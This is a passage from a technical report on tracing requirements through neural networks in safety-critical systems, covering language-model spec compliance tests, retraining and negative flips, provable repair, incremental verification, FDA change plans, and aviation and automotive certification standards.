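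OpenAI's own test suite has fewer prompts per clause, with 596 prompts for 225 clauses (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Each prompt has a short note on what counts as compliance, and a researcher reviewed both the prompt and the note. An automated grader scores each answer from 1 to 7 five times, and the answer passes if the median is 6 or 7. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

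These overall figures are useful for comparing models, but the evidence for any single clause is weak. By the same calculation as for R1, 20 passes out of 20 rule out only failure rates above 14%, and three out of three rule out only those above 63%. The prompts also aren't a random sample of real conversations. Guo and Wolfe call their suite a "low-resolution view" and note that it uses simple everyday situations instead of adversarial ones.

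Results can also depend on the kind of rule. *TenetBench* (2026) tests models against professional codes of ethics instead of developers' rules, and finds that most models comply with prohibitions about twice as often as with obligations (29% against 14%). In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should report how well their models follow their published rules and how they ensure this. Such reports would be much more informative if they gave results for each clause instead of one overall percentage.

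#### When the rule is at fault

Tracing a failed test back to its requirement can reveal a badly worded requirement rather than a fault in the model. One OpenAI rule in Ahmed and colleagues' study required the model to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life.

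Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such problems by generating over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice, and comparing the answers of 12 models. They then had three models judge whether five OpenAI models had followed the Model Spec. All five violated it on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. If very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, so some of these failures may be judging errors.

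In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) checked the text of the Model Spec itself for conflicting rules. They split the August 2026 version into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behavior, and grouped related rules of equal authority. They then used a language model to search for situations where two rules apply and no answer can satisfy both. Two human reviewers confirmed five of the 13 conflicts it flagged.

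Xie and colleagues reported five conflicts between rules to OpenAI, which responded positively. In one, a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and return only the code. One rule forbids changes the user didn't ask for, but under another, code should normally run. In a second conflict, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for an automated system. One rule forbids comments, and another requires the model to point out the false statement. In both cases, some answers that pass a test for one rule will fail a test for the other.

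They also found a traceability gap in the Model Spec itself. Many of its rules have short labels, and OpenAI groups its test prompts by these labels. But 126 of the 405 rules had no label, so a test suite organized this way has no entry for them.

### Behavior that no requirement mentions

Tests and proofs on the finished network can show that it meets a requirement in the conditions they cover, but they can't show that every behavior of the network traces to a requirement, because they leave a reviewer no unused code to notice, like the service-mode line in `brake_request`.

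A detector that reports a pedestrian in every image would pass all 1.7 million tests of R1, and a verifier would prove that its answers are stable. Tests would expose the network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter only if the test images included cones.

Networks with few inputs are an exception. For a brake network that takes only distance and closing speed, engineers could divide the input range into boxes, set a minimum and maximum acceptable brake demand for each box, and have a verifier prove that the network stays within those limits. Every output would then fall under a requirement, even though no single weight does. Engineers can't do this for camera images, because they would have to state which of the possible images contain a pedestrian. They can't do it for a language model either, because they would need rules that determine what the model should say in every possible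 conversation. For some of the requests that Zhang and colleagues generated, the models gave very different answers that all complied with the Model Spec.

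## What has to be redone when a requirement changes

Change impact analysis means working out which artifacts and evidence a team has to redo after a change. In ordinary software, engineers do this mostly by following trace links. Suppose the designers decide that pressing the accelerator 80% of the way, rather than 90%, should cancel automatic braking. An engineer follows the links from HLR-7 to LLR-7.1, to one number in `brake_request`, and to the tests TC-7.1a and TC-7.1b. The tests need new values, and a tester has to repeat TC-7 on the real hardware. LLR-7.2, which sets how often the scheduler calls the function, doesn't depend on the pedal threshold, so the scheduler and its test stay as they are.

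*Learning to Formulate* (2026) applies the same rule to computer-checked proofs about hardware and software designs. After a change, its tool rechecks whatever changed and everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly, and keeps the rest. For one design with five refinement steps, this cut the number of solver queries from 92 to 27. The rule is sound only if the tool has a complete record of the dependencies. For a neural network, that record would connect every training image to nearly every weight, and nearly every weight to every output, so the rule would still be sound but the team would have to redo almost everything.

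### Adding wheelchair users to R1

Suppose the team extends R1, the requirement to detect pedestrians at 10 to 50 meters, to people in wheelchairs. The team should first test the existing detector on them. SMIRK's detector recognized a child after training only on adults, so the old network may already detect wheelchair users well enough. If it does, the weights don't change, the old evidence remains valid, and the team only has to add the new test results.

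If the detector fails, the team has to change its data. A seventh pose in the breakdown of R1's operating conditions adds 960 cells to the existing 5,760. The team also has to check the old images, because any in which annotators left wheelchair users unlabeled, or labeled the wheelchair as a vehicle, now train the network to violate R1.

The loss term for R3, which forbids reporting one object as both pedestrian and vehicle, stays the same. But the network may give a wheelchair user fairly high scores for both labels because of the wheels, and the term then lowers both scores. The team has to check that the new labels outweigh this effect. The architecture may not need to change, unless the detector uses body parts as concepts. In that case, the team may have to revise LLR-1.4, which misses a wheelchair user if only the head is visible.

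Until the team retrains the network, it can use the links to find what has to be redone. Retraining changes nearly every weight, and the new weights can alter the output for any image, including one of a standing adult in daylight. The team therefore has to test all 6,720 cells, not just the 960 new ones. At 299 tests per cell, that takes about 2 million tests instead of about 287,000.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) describes the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It draws on Google's experience with prediction systems, where adding or removing one input can change how the model uses all the others. The principle also covers changes to training settings, sampling methods and the choice of data. In ordinary software, engineers can draw strict boundaries around a component and change it in isolation, but the paper considers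 such boundaries difficult to enforce in machine learning.

CACE doesn't predict how much will change, though. A retrained detector might give the same answer as before for 99% of images, so the team needs to measure how many answers changed.

### Negative flips

A new network can be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) calls such a case a negative flip. Suppose the old detector gets 9,000 of 10,000 test images right and the new one gets 9,100 right. If the new detector fixed 500 of the old mistakes, it must also have got 400 images wrong that the old one got right. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of all images, here 4%. The two accuracy figures don't determine this rate, because they are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 900 negative flips.

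Even retraining on identical data causes negative flips. Yan and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, twice on ImageNet. The two versions had almost the same error rate, 30.24% and 30.29%, but on 6.44% of all images the first was right and the second was wrong.

They tried several ways to reduce this:

- The simplest gives extra weight in the loss to training images that the old network classified correctly.
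- Focal distillation adds a loss term that pulls the new network's scores toward the old network's scores, with a stronger pull where the old network was right. For one image, the term is (1 + 5*c*) · ½‖new scores − old scores‖², where *c* is 1 if the old network was right and 0 otherwise.
- An ensemble averages the scores of several networks with different starting weights, so the peculiarities of each one matter less. Both the old and the new version have to be ensembles.

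The table gives the negative flip rates for a network retrained on the same data, and for one expanded from 500 to 1,000 classes and tested on the original 500.

| Method | Same data | More classes |
|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 6.44% | 8.05% |
| Extra weight on old successes | 5.72% | 7.70% |
| Focal distillation | 2.35% | 7.37% |
| Ensembles | 1.70% | 6.72% |

Focal distillation did well in the first column and raised the error rate only slightly, to 30.47%. But it needs careful tuning. When the researchers changed the 5 in the formula to 20, the flip rate rose to 6.94%, worse than with no treatment. The ensembles used 16 networks each, which takes too much computation for most products. *ELODI* (2022) describes a method that aims for the same benefit with a single network.

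The methods help much less in the second column, which is closer to the wheelchair case because the network has to learn something new. This is partly because the untreated network's error rate on the original classes rose from 19.30% to 23.65%. A rise of 4.35 points means at least 4.35% negative flips, and the remaining negative flips were offset by images that the new network corrected. Distillation can also preserve the old detector's scores for wheelchair users, which the team wants to get rid of, so the team would have to switch off the extra loss term for those images.

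Yan and colleagues found that negative flips tend to be images with uncertain predictions, but uncertainty didn't separate them clearly from other images. Engineers therefore have to find them by running both versions of the network on the same labeled test set. This is worth doing because they can look at 400 flipped images one by one. They should also count the flips in each slice of the test set, since 400 flips on distant, half-hidden pedestrians are a different problem from 400 on children close to the car.

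### Changing only part of the network

Teams often fine-tune a network, which means training existing weights further on new data, but this alone doesn't prevent negative flips. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned two networks from the same ImageNet weights to recognize plants and animals, and 7.77% of the images flipped from right to wrong. They also found flips when the new network started from the old network's weights.

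Freezing some layers preserves more evidence. If the detector computes `head`, `torso` and `legs` in frozen layers, the test results for those three scores remain valid, and the team only has to retrain and retest the later layers. But if the frozen layers don't distinguish a wheelchair from a shopping cart, training the later layers won't help. Gradient routing also limits which weights change, by confining updates from wheelchair images to a reserved region, but that region still contributes to every output.

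A carmaker that buys its detector from a supplier may want evidence that the supplier made only the change it described. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes proofs that an updated model differs from a trusted one only within agreed limits, such as the overall size of the change or the number of weights affected, without revealing the weights. These proofs guard against hidden manipulation of the model, but they don't limit the effect on its output, since a small change to the weights can push a borderline image across the detection threshold.

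The team could also keep the old network unchanged and train a second one to detect wheelchair users. If the car brakes when either network reports a person, it still detects every pedestrian that the old network detects, so those test results remain valid. But the car also brakes for false alarms from either network, so the team has to measure false alarms again. Sculley and colleagues recommend separate models for problems that divide naturally, but they warn against training a second model to correct the first one's output, because improving the first model can then make the whole system worse.

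### Provable repair

A team can avoid retraining the network by calculating the smallest change to its weights that fixes a given list of mistakes. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) shows how to do this for one layer at a time.

The difficulty is that a weight in a ReLU network affects both the size of the output and which units are switched on. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by making two copies of the network. The first copy never changes, and it determines which units are on. The second copy computes the output, and only its weights change. For any fixed input, the output then depends linearly on the changes to one layer, so a standard linear program can find the best changes.

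Their example is a small network with one input, which outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repaired network must output between −1 and −0.8 for the first input and between −0.2 and 0 for the second. If Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ are the changes to three first-layer parameters, the linear program is

minimize |Δ₂| + |Δ₃| + |Δ₄| subject to

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0

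The solution is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 1.133 and Δ₄ = 0, which gives outputs of exactly −0.8 and −0.2. Δ₂ corrects the first output but lowers the second from −1 to −1.9, and Δ₃ then raises the second to −0.2.

The repair also changes outputs it was not meant to change. For inputs around 1, the original network's output was close to −1. The repaired network outputs about −1.6 just below 1 and about −0.47 just above it. The output jumps because the units still switch on at the same inputs as before, although the values have changed. A tiny change in the input can now cause a large change in the output, which would violate a requirement for bounded sensitivity.

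Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights. It recognized 93.6% of ordinary photographs from nine classes but only 18.6% of 752 unusually difficult ones. The best repair took eight and a half minutes and made it classify all 752 correctly, but lowered its accuracy on the ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning also fixed all 752, but took between one and three hours and lowered that accuracy by 13.4 to 15.4 points. For two of the ten layers they tried, the repair method proved that no repair existed, which fine-tuning cannot do.

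The side effects were much smaller for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs. The repair covered ten two-dimensional regions of flight situations and is guaranteed at every point in them. On 5,466 other situations that the old network had handled correctly, the repaired network made no errors, while a fine-tuned network got 650 wrong.

For R1, the method could guarantee correct answers for a few hundred known images of wheelchair users, but not for new images. The team would still have to repeat the old tests, given the loss of 5.3 points on ordinary photographs. This kind of repair seems best suited to urgent fixes for specific, known failures.

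### Splitting the data among sub-models

Sometimes a team has to remove training data, for example because a person withdraws consent for the use of their images. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) describes a training method called SISA that limits how much has to be retrained. The team divides the training data into shards and trains one sub-model on each, with no exchange of information between them. The finished system combines the sub-models' answers. When someone withdraws an image, the team retrains only the sub-model that used it. The team also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the weights before adding each slice. Retraining can then start from the last weights saved before the image was added.

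This gives a clean trace from an image to a group of weights, and it can also keep earlier test results valid. Suppose nine sub-models vote on whether an image contains a pedestrian, and the team retrains one of them. If at least five of the other eight agreed on the answer, the retrained sub-model can't change the result. A team that has logged the votes needs to repeat only the tests in which the other eight were split four to four.

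However, each sub-model learns from less data. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), SISA keeps its accuracy on simple tasks, but complex ones require extra help, such as starting from a network trained on other data. SISA also doesn't confine the wheelchair change to a few sub-models. At least five of the nine have to recognize wheelchair users for the majority vote to be correct, so the team would have to retrain most of the system.

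### Reusing proofs

A proof about one set of weights doesn't apply to another, but parts of it may still be useful. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) start from a proof that records a range of possible values for each layer, and consider two kinds of change.

In the first case, the network stays the same but has to handle a wider range of inputs. If the values after the first two layers still fall within the old limits, the rest of the old proof holds. In the paper's example, each of two inputs may now reach 1.1 instead of 1, and the old limit for a unit in the second layer is 12. A quick interval calculation gives a new upper bound of 12.4, which exceeds that limit, but an exact calculation gives 6.2, so the old proof still works.

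In the second kind of change, fine-tuning has altered the weights slightly. A verifier can then check each layer separately to see whether inputs in its old range still produce outputs in the next layer's old input range. These checks are small and can run in parallel.

Cheng and Yan tested reusing an old proof on a 1:10 scale car that follows a track using a camera. Verifying the network for a wider input range took 0.16% to 5.27% of the original verification time, and verifying new weights took 4% to 38%. But they froze the layers that process the image and left them out of the proof, because verification tools couldn't handle them. In the worst case, none of the old proof can be reused.

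*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the old proof's case splits instead of its ranges. IVAN records which ReLU units were worth splitting into cases and starts the new proof from those splits. It computes all the bounds again for the new weights, so an outdated proof can slow the new proof down but can't produce a false result.

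On networks whose weights had been rounded to save memory, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for collision-avoidance networks. One proof took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5. The speedup shrinks as the weights change more. With random changes of up to 2% to every weight, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast. With changes of up to 10%, it was slower than verifying from scratch on four of the five networks. Full retraining usually changes the weights far more than that, so IVAN probably won't save time after it.

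Ugare and colleagues prove how far the last layer's weights can move, if no other layer changes, before the old splits might stop working. In the simplest case, the limit is the proof's margin divided by the largest norm of that layer's input vector. With a margin of 0.5 and a largest norm of 10, the weights can move a total distance of 0.05.

More recent work has improved the technique without removing this limit. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) also reuses results from a similar network, but guides the search by the likelihood of finding a counterexample. Other methods apply when the requirement changes and the weights don't. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) keeps a list of impossible combinations of unit states, which remains valid when engineers narrow the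 question, and reports speedups of up to 1.9 times. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) finds that a related method, which reuses ranges from earlier proofs about the same network, is very unlikely to save time on some networks. The paper's tool predicts when this will happen and skips the reuse, which made it 1.13 times as fast on average as the earlier method.

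### Approving updates in advance

Requiring a new application for every retrained model may discourage useful improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. FDA staff explained in a webinar that, under Section 515C of the law on medical devices, changes consistent with an authorized plan don't need a further application. The exemption applies to all medical devices, not just those with AI.

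The current guidance for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued that August. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will develop, test and release them. In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous version, this covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
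- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The 2024 text also has a section on traceability between the first two parts, so a reviewer can find the procedures for each planned change. These links are easier to maintain than links to weights because they connect a kind of change to the tests that every such change must pass. An appendix applies the idea to hypothetical products, including software that assesses skin lesions and software that recommends ventilator settings.

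A similar plan for the braking function might allow the team to retrain the detector on new pedestrian images. The protocol could require 299 successful tests in every cell, a negative flip rate below 1%, and no negative flips within 20 meters. The team would have to write down these limits before it knew the results, so that it would not be tempted to choose limits the new network happens to meet.

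A plan covers only the changes its authors foresaw. If nobody thought of wheelchair users, retraining for them would fall outside the plan. The guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may propose other approaches.

### Which evidence survives

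After retraining, a team can keep evidence that doesn't refer to the old weights. For example, it can keep the proof of R2 and only has to check the signs of the new weights. It can't keep a test result for R1, because that result applies only to the old network.

| Evidence | After retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees by construction for R2 and R3 | Keep | They hold for all permitted weights |
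| Code and unit tests of the tracker and brake controller | Keep | The code hasn't changed |
| Image labels | Keep after review | "Pedestrian" now has a wider meaning |
| Final test images | Keep if unused in developing the new version | Otherwise the results may be too optimistic |
| Test results for R1, in old and new slices | Renew | Any output may have changed |
| Tests of concept scores | Renew, unless those layers were frozen | The scores depend on the weights |
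| Proofs about a particular weight file | Renew | Old proofs can only save time |
| Comparison of the network with the code in the car | Renew | The permitted difference depends on the new network's errors |
| Tests of the complete car | Renew | The tracker and brake controller receive different detections |

In the second row, the tracker's code may be unchanged and correct, but its designers may have assumed that pedestrians move at walking speed, and someone in a powered wheelchair can go faster. That assumption should be written as a requirement linked to R1, so that ordinary change impact analysis would find it.

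## What regulators and standards now ask to be traced

Aviation regulators no longer expect a trace link to end at a trained weight. The European regulator, EASA, asks for trace links through the whole process that produced the network. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cares more about requirements that a team can check on the finished network. An international standard that both might accept was still a draft in October 2026.

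### EASA's learning assurance

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They refine requirements on the way down to the code, then test each level on the way up. In a joint project in 2020, EASA and Daedalean turned the V into a W for machine learning. The first V goes down from the requirements to the data and training, then up to the tests of the trained model. The second covers implementing the model on the aircraft's computer and testing the result. The system requirements at the start and the system tests at the end stay conventional.

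EASA's March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, sets numbered objectives for this process. The levels in the title are degrees of autonomy, not assurance levels, and cover systems that assist people or act under full human oversight. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned actions that give confidence in such a process. Several objectives require traceability links, and the last column of the table applies these objectives to the braking function, although EASA's guidance covers only aviation.

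| Objective | Link | For the braking function |
|---|---|---|
| DA-03 | Operating conditions of the network to those of the system | Height in pixels to distance on the road |
| DA-04, DM-07 | Datasets to their sources, through every processing step | Image 48213 to the original recording |
| LM-02 | Loss function to performance metrics | The R3 loss term to the rate of double labels |
| LM-09 | Test results to the safety assessment | Miss rate to the hazard of hitting a pedestrian |
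| LM-10, LM-16 | Requirements to tests of the trained network | R1 to its test images |
| IMP-06 | Trained network to its implementation | Weight file to the code in the car |
| IMP-11, IMP-12 | Requirements to tests on the target computer | R1 to tests on the car's processor |

DA-03 is qualified by "when applicable" because a network can have conditions with no counterpart at system level, such as blur from a vibrating camera. The network's range may also be narrower than the system's. A link between the two ranges would have revealed that the Runway Sign Classifier's data requirements covered only part of the required distances.

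A team that buys or downloads images also doesn't have to trace them back to their original source. It can choose a later point as the origin if it explains how the data was managed before then.

In LM-16, EASA asks the team to confirm that it has evaluated performance for all pairs of operating parameters. The wording could mean every pair of conditions or every pair of their values. Either way, the team could leave out the crouching pedestrian on a snowy night, because that case combines three conditions.

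#### Requirements with no parent

EASA accepts that some requirements from data management, training and implementation won't trace to higher-level requirements. As in DO-178C, these are derived requirements. The team must validate them and pass them to the people who assess the system's safety (DA-08 and DA-09).

In the `brake_request` example, one of the three low-level requirements was derived. For a network, EASA's list of possible sources of derived requirements includes the operating conditions, the data quality requirements, the architecture, the training settings and the loss function, so most of the design could consist of derived requirements. A safety assessor can work out what happens if the software ignores a broken pedal sensor. A requirement that night images count double in the loss is much harder to assess, because nobody knows its effect until the team has trained and tested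 the network.

None of the objectives requires a link to individual weights. EASA relies partly on explanations to guard against unintended behavior. The team should identify who needs explanations (EXP-01), describe what each group needs (EXP-02), and document methods that meet those needs (EXP-03). The suggested methods for image networks include pictures of what a filter responds to and maps of the pixels that influenced an output. Cima and colleagues rated such methods mostly as sanity checks, so the reliance on explanations is the weakest part of the framework. EASA also concedes that the W-shaped process may not make the inside of a neural network transparent enough.

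EASA's rule for ready-made models, RU-03, requires a team that uses only some of a model's functions to analyze the unused ones and prepare to deactivate them. If the braking team buys a detector that also recognizes boats and zebras, the team can switch off those two outputs, but it can't remove the weights behind them, because the same weights help to detect pedestrians. RU-03 makes sense for outputs, but following it doesn't remove an unused function from the model the way deleting the service-mode line removed unneeded code from `brake_request`.

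#### What to repeat after a change

The concept paper also lists which objectives a team must revisit when it reuses an approved model. If only the processor changes, the training evidence stays valid and the team repeats the implementation work. If the system moves to another airport, the team must collect data for the new conditions and repeat most of the training and testing objectives, but it can keep its description of the architecture. After any kind of change, the team must repeat the final checks that the verification is complete.

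This is more useful than a bare instruction to analyze the impact. But the framework mostly specifies what developers should achieve, not how. According to Werner and colleagues, it gives only limited guidance on translating assumptions about the system's operation into learning assurance artifacts and keeping them traceable.

### From guidance to rules

The concept paper isn't binding. On 10 November 2025, EASA began turning its approach into rules with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation.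 The regulations EASA intends to amend include those on airworthiness and drones, according to its terms of reference for the work.

The AI Act uses "traceability" in another sense. It requires high-risk systems to log relevant events automatically, so that people can later reconstruct how the system functioned. The concept paper has a similar objective, EXP-09, for recordings that can explain the system's behavior after an incident. These logs would show that the car didn't brake and what the detector reported at the time, but they wouldn't link the detector's output to a requirement.

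In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. It extends the scope to advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all, and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning complicates the data links because a program that learns by trial and error generates much of its own training data. A link from an example to its source may therefore lead back to an earlier version of the same network.

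EASA (2026) explained its reason for changing the chain in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities. It wrote that learned behavior may be difficult to describe fully through the usual flow-down of requirements, and that a model's behavior can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

### The joint standard

The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on a counterpart for machine learning, numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 slides on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), start from the premise that the low-level design is "not directly traceable to functional needs". The slides contrast this with conventional engineering, in which people design software for other people to read and the source code traces to functional requirements.

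The draft treats one or more models and the data processing they need as a single unit, called a machine learning constituent. System-level requirements guide the unit's performance, data quality and development process. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes two linked development cycles much like EASA's. The first covers defining, training and verifying the model, and the second covers implementing and integrating it. DO-178C still governs the software that runs the model. But a team can't check part by part whether the implementation behaves like the trained model, so it has to check this after integration.

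The standard's first issue covers only supervised learning that ends before the system goes into service, and only up to level C. A team still has to do the usual hazard analysis, and can't use the standard if that analysis calls for level A or B.

The committee had hoped to publish ED-324 in June 2026. A first ballot in 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) also called it a draft. EUROCAE plans separate reports on use cases and reinforcement learning for June 2027.

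### The FAA and the finished network

The delay matters to EASA, which wants the standard in time for its own rules. The FAA has a more basic objection. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, report its concern that the draft emphasizes the development process over the evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA wants applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of a trained model and then show that the deployed system meets them. For the braking function, with invented limits, they might look like this:

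- Precision, or how closely outputs match the expected ones in the data: each box shall overlap the labeled box by at least 70%.
- Behavior, inside and outside the intended operating conditions: outside them, the function shall warn the driver.
- Expected error in use: the detector shall miss fewer than 1% of pedestrians.
- Level of confidence: the team shall demonstrate that miss rate with 95% confidence.
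- Sensitivity to small input changes: brake demand shall change by at most 1.5 points per km/h.
- Data completeness: the data shall cover all valid inputs.

All of these can trace to a measurement or a proof, and most can trace to one on the finished network, which is an advantage over a link to a training setting. But the FAA's definition of behavior has a gap, because it counts every output inside the operating conditions as intended and only outputs outside them as unintended. If a network reports a traffic cone as a helicopter on an ordinary sunny day, that counts as intended behavior with an error, and the error appears in the figures only if the data includes cones.

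#### The Collins cruise-level network

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. When a project raises a new question, the agency and the applicant can agree on a method of compliance in a document called an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used an issue paper for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

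Collins began with a white paper on the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results showing that it met its requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out the method of compliance for this function. So even the FAA's example includes evidence about the process. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the network got no relief in assurance for being only a part of a larger software product. (Cofer works for Collins, so this isn't an outsider's account.)

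The case shows that a team can get a neural network through the existing system, but it was about as easy as a case could be. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so if that algorithm remains available, engineers can run it on any input and compare the answers. They can't do this for R1, because nobody has an algorithm that gives the right answer for every image in it. The case was also easier because Level D doesn't require low-level requirements, so the missing link wasn't an obstacle.

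### Road vehicles and general industry

For cars, the closest counterpart is ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a working camera can't see through fog.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle function, then derive dataset requirements from the AI safety requirements. They use the results of analyses and tests in an assurance argument that the system is safe enough. For R1, the chain would look much like the one in AMLAS.

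ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 is a technical report on functional safety and AI across industries, so it offers guidance but contains no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can use existing safety standards for Class I. Class II needs other known methods in addition to those standards. For Class III, no sufficient set of methods is known. The classification lets a team keep ordinary trace links for the parts of a system where they work. ISO and IEC plan to add requirements in a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

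### Process or product?

| | Links a team provides | In place of a link to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| EASA | From requirements through conditions, data and training to tests and code | Evidence about each step, plus explanations |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | From system requirements to the constituent, its data, model and code | Performance of the whole constituent |
| FAA | From requirements for six characteristics to evidence about the deployed system | Measurements of the finished model |
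| ISO/PAS 8800 | From vehicle safety requirements to AI requirements, data and tests | An assurance argument |

EASA's approach can help catch omissions that tests miss. If nobody thought of wheelchair users, they will probably be missing from both the training and test images, and the detector will pass its tests. A reviewer who follows the links from R1 to the operating conditions might notice the omission before anyone trains a network.

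Two cases provide good evidence for the FAA's position. In both the highway networks of Cheng and colleagues and SMIRK's pedestrian detector, the links to the data looked fine, and only an examination of the finished network revealed the problem.

The two positions overlap. The FAA's sixth characteristic, data completeness, concerns the data used to build the model, so a team can't measure it on a finished network. EASA requires tests of the trained network and again of the implemented one. The positions probably differ mainly in how much credit a team gets for a well-documented process with only adequate results, or for excellent results with little documentation.

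A more practical argument for the draft joint standard is that, without a common method, manufacturers may have to certify the same network twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues think this could make some safety improvements too expensive. ISO/PAS 8800 is more flexible, since a team can build its argument from whatever evidence suits its network. But this also leaves more to the assessor's judgment, and two assessors may want quite different levels of detail.

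### Why levels A and B remain closed

EASA initially accepts networks trained by supervised learning only at levels C and D, and those trained without labels only at level D. Its reasons are that there is little operating experience and that nobody yet has an acceptable way to show compliance with some objectives at the highest levels. The committee behind ED-324 couldn't agree on guidance for levels A and B.

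LM-04, one of the difficult objectives, requires a quantified bound on how much worse the network may perform on new data. EASA acknowledges that the theoretical bounds are often too loose for large networks. A team can get a bound from testing instead, but stricter safety targets require much more testing. For large airplanes, the usual target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a team would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. For the major failures associated with level C, the target is one in 100,000 hours, and the same calculation gives 34 years.

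Developers of conventional level A software don't test it for that long either. They rely on detailed requirements, reviews of the code against those requirements, and structural coverage. A trained network lacks these, so the broken trace is most serious where testing is least able to make up for it.

Better evidence about the data might make up for some of this, but the methods for producing it aren't ready. EASA commissioned a two-year study of these methods, MLEAP, whose final report of May 2024 identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the tools and methods tested could isolate even a subset of these factors, and all needed careful interpretation by experts.

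Aviation's system guidelines normally let engineers build a level B function from two independent parts developed to level C. EASA rules out any such reduction for items within a machine learning constituent, so engineers can't use redundancy to get around the limit. The rule also seems to exclude the two-network version of the Runway Sign Classifier, which was meant to reach level C with networks that each met only level D.

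Outside the aircraft, EASA's limits differ slightly from those in the 2025 draft of ED-324. Air traffic control software has its own assurance levels, from 1 (the most demanding) to 4. EASA excludes levels 1 and 2, whereas the draft would allow level 2, so a level 2 ground system could follow the new standard and still be too critical for EASA to accept.

A ban by assurance level is also rather blunt, because it treats a camera network with millions of weights the same as a small network with two inputs. Engineers may be able to check every possible input to the small network or prove that all its outputs stay within limits, which would mostly remove the worry about unseen data. Such networks would be a sensible place to start if regulators open level B. EASA says it will revisit the limit as experience grows, but that experience will have to come from levels C and D.
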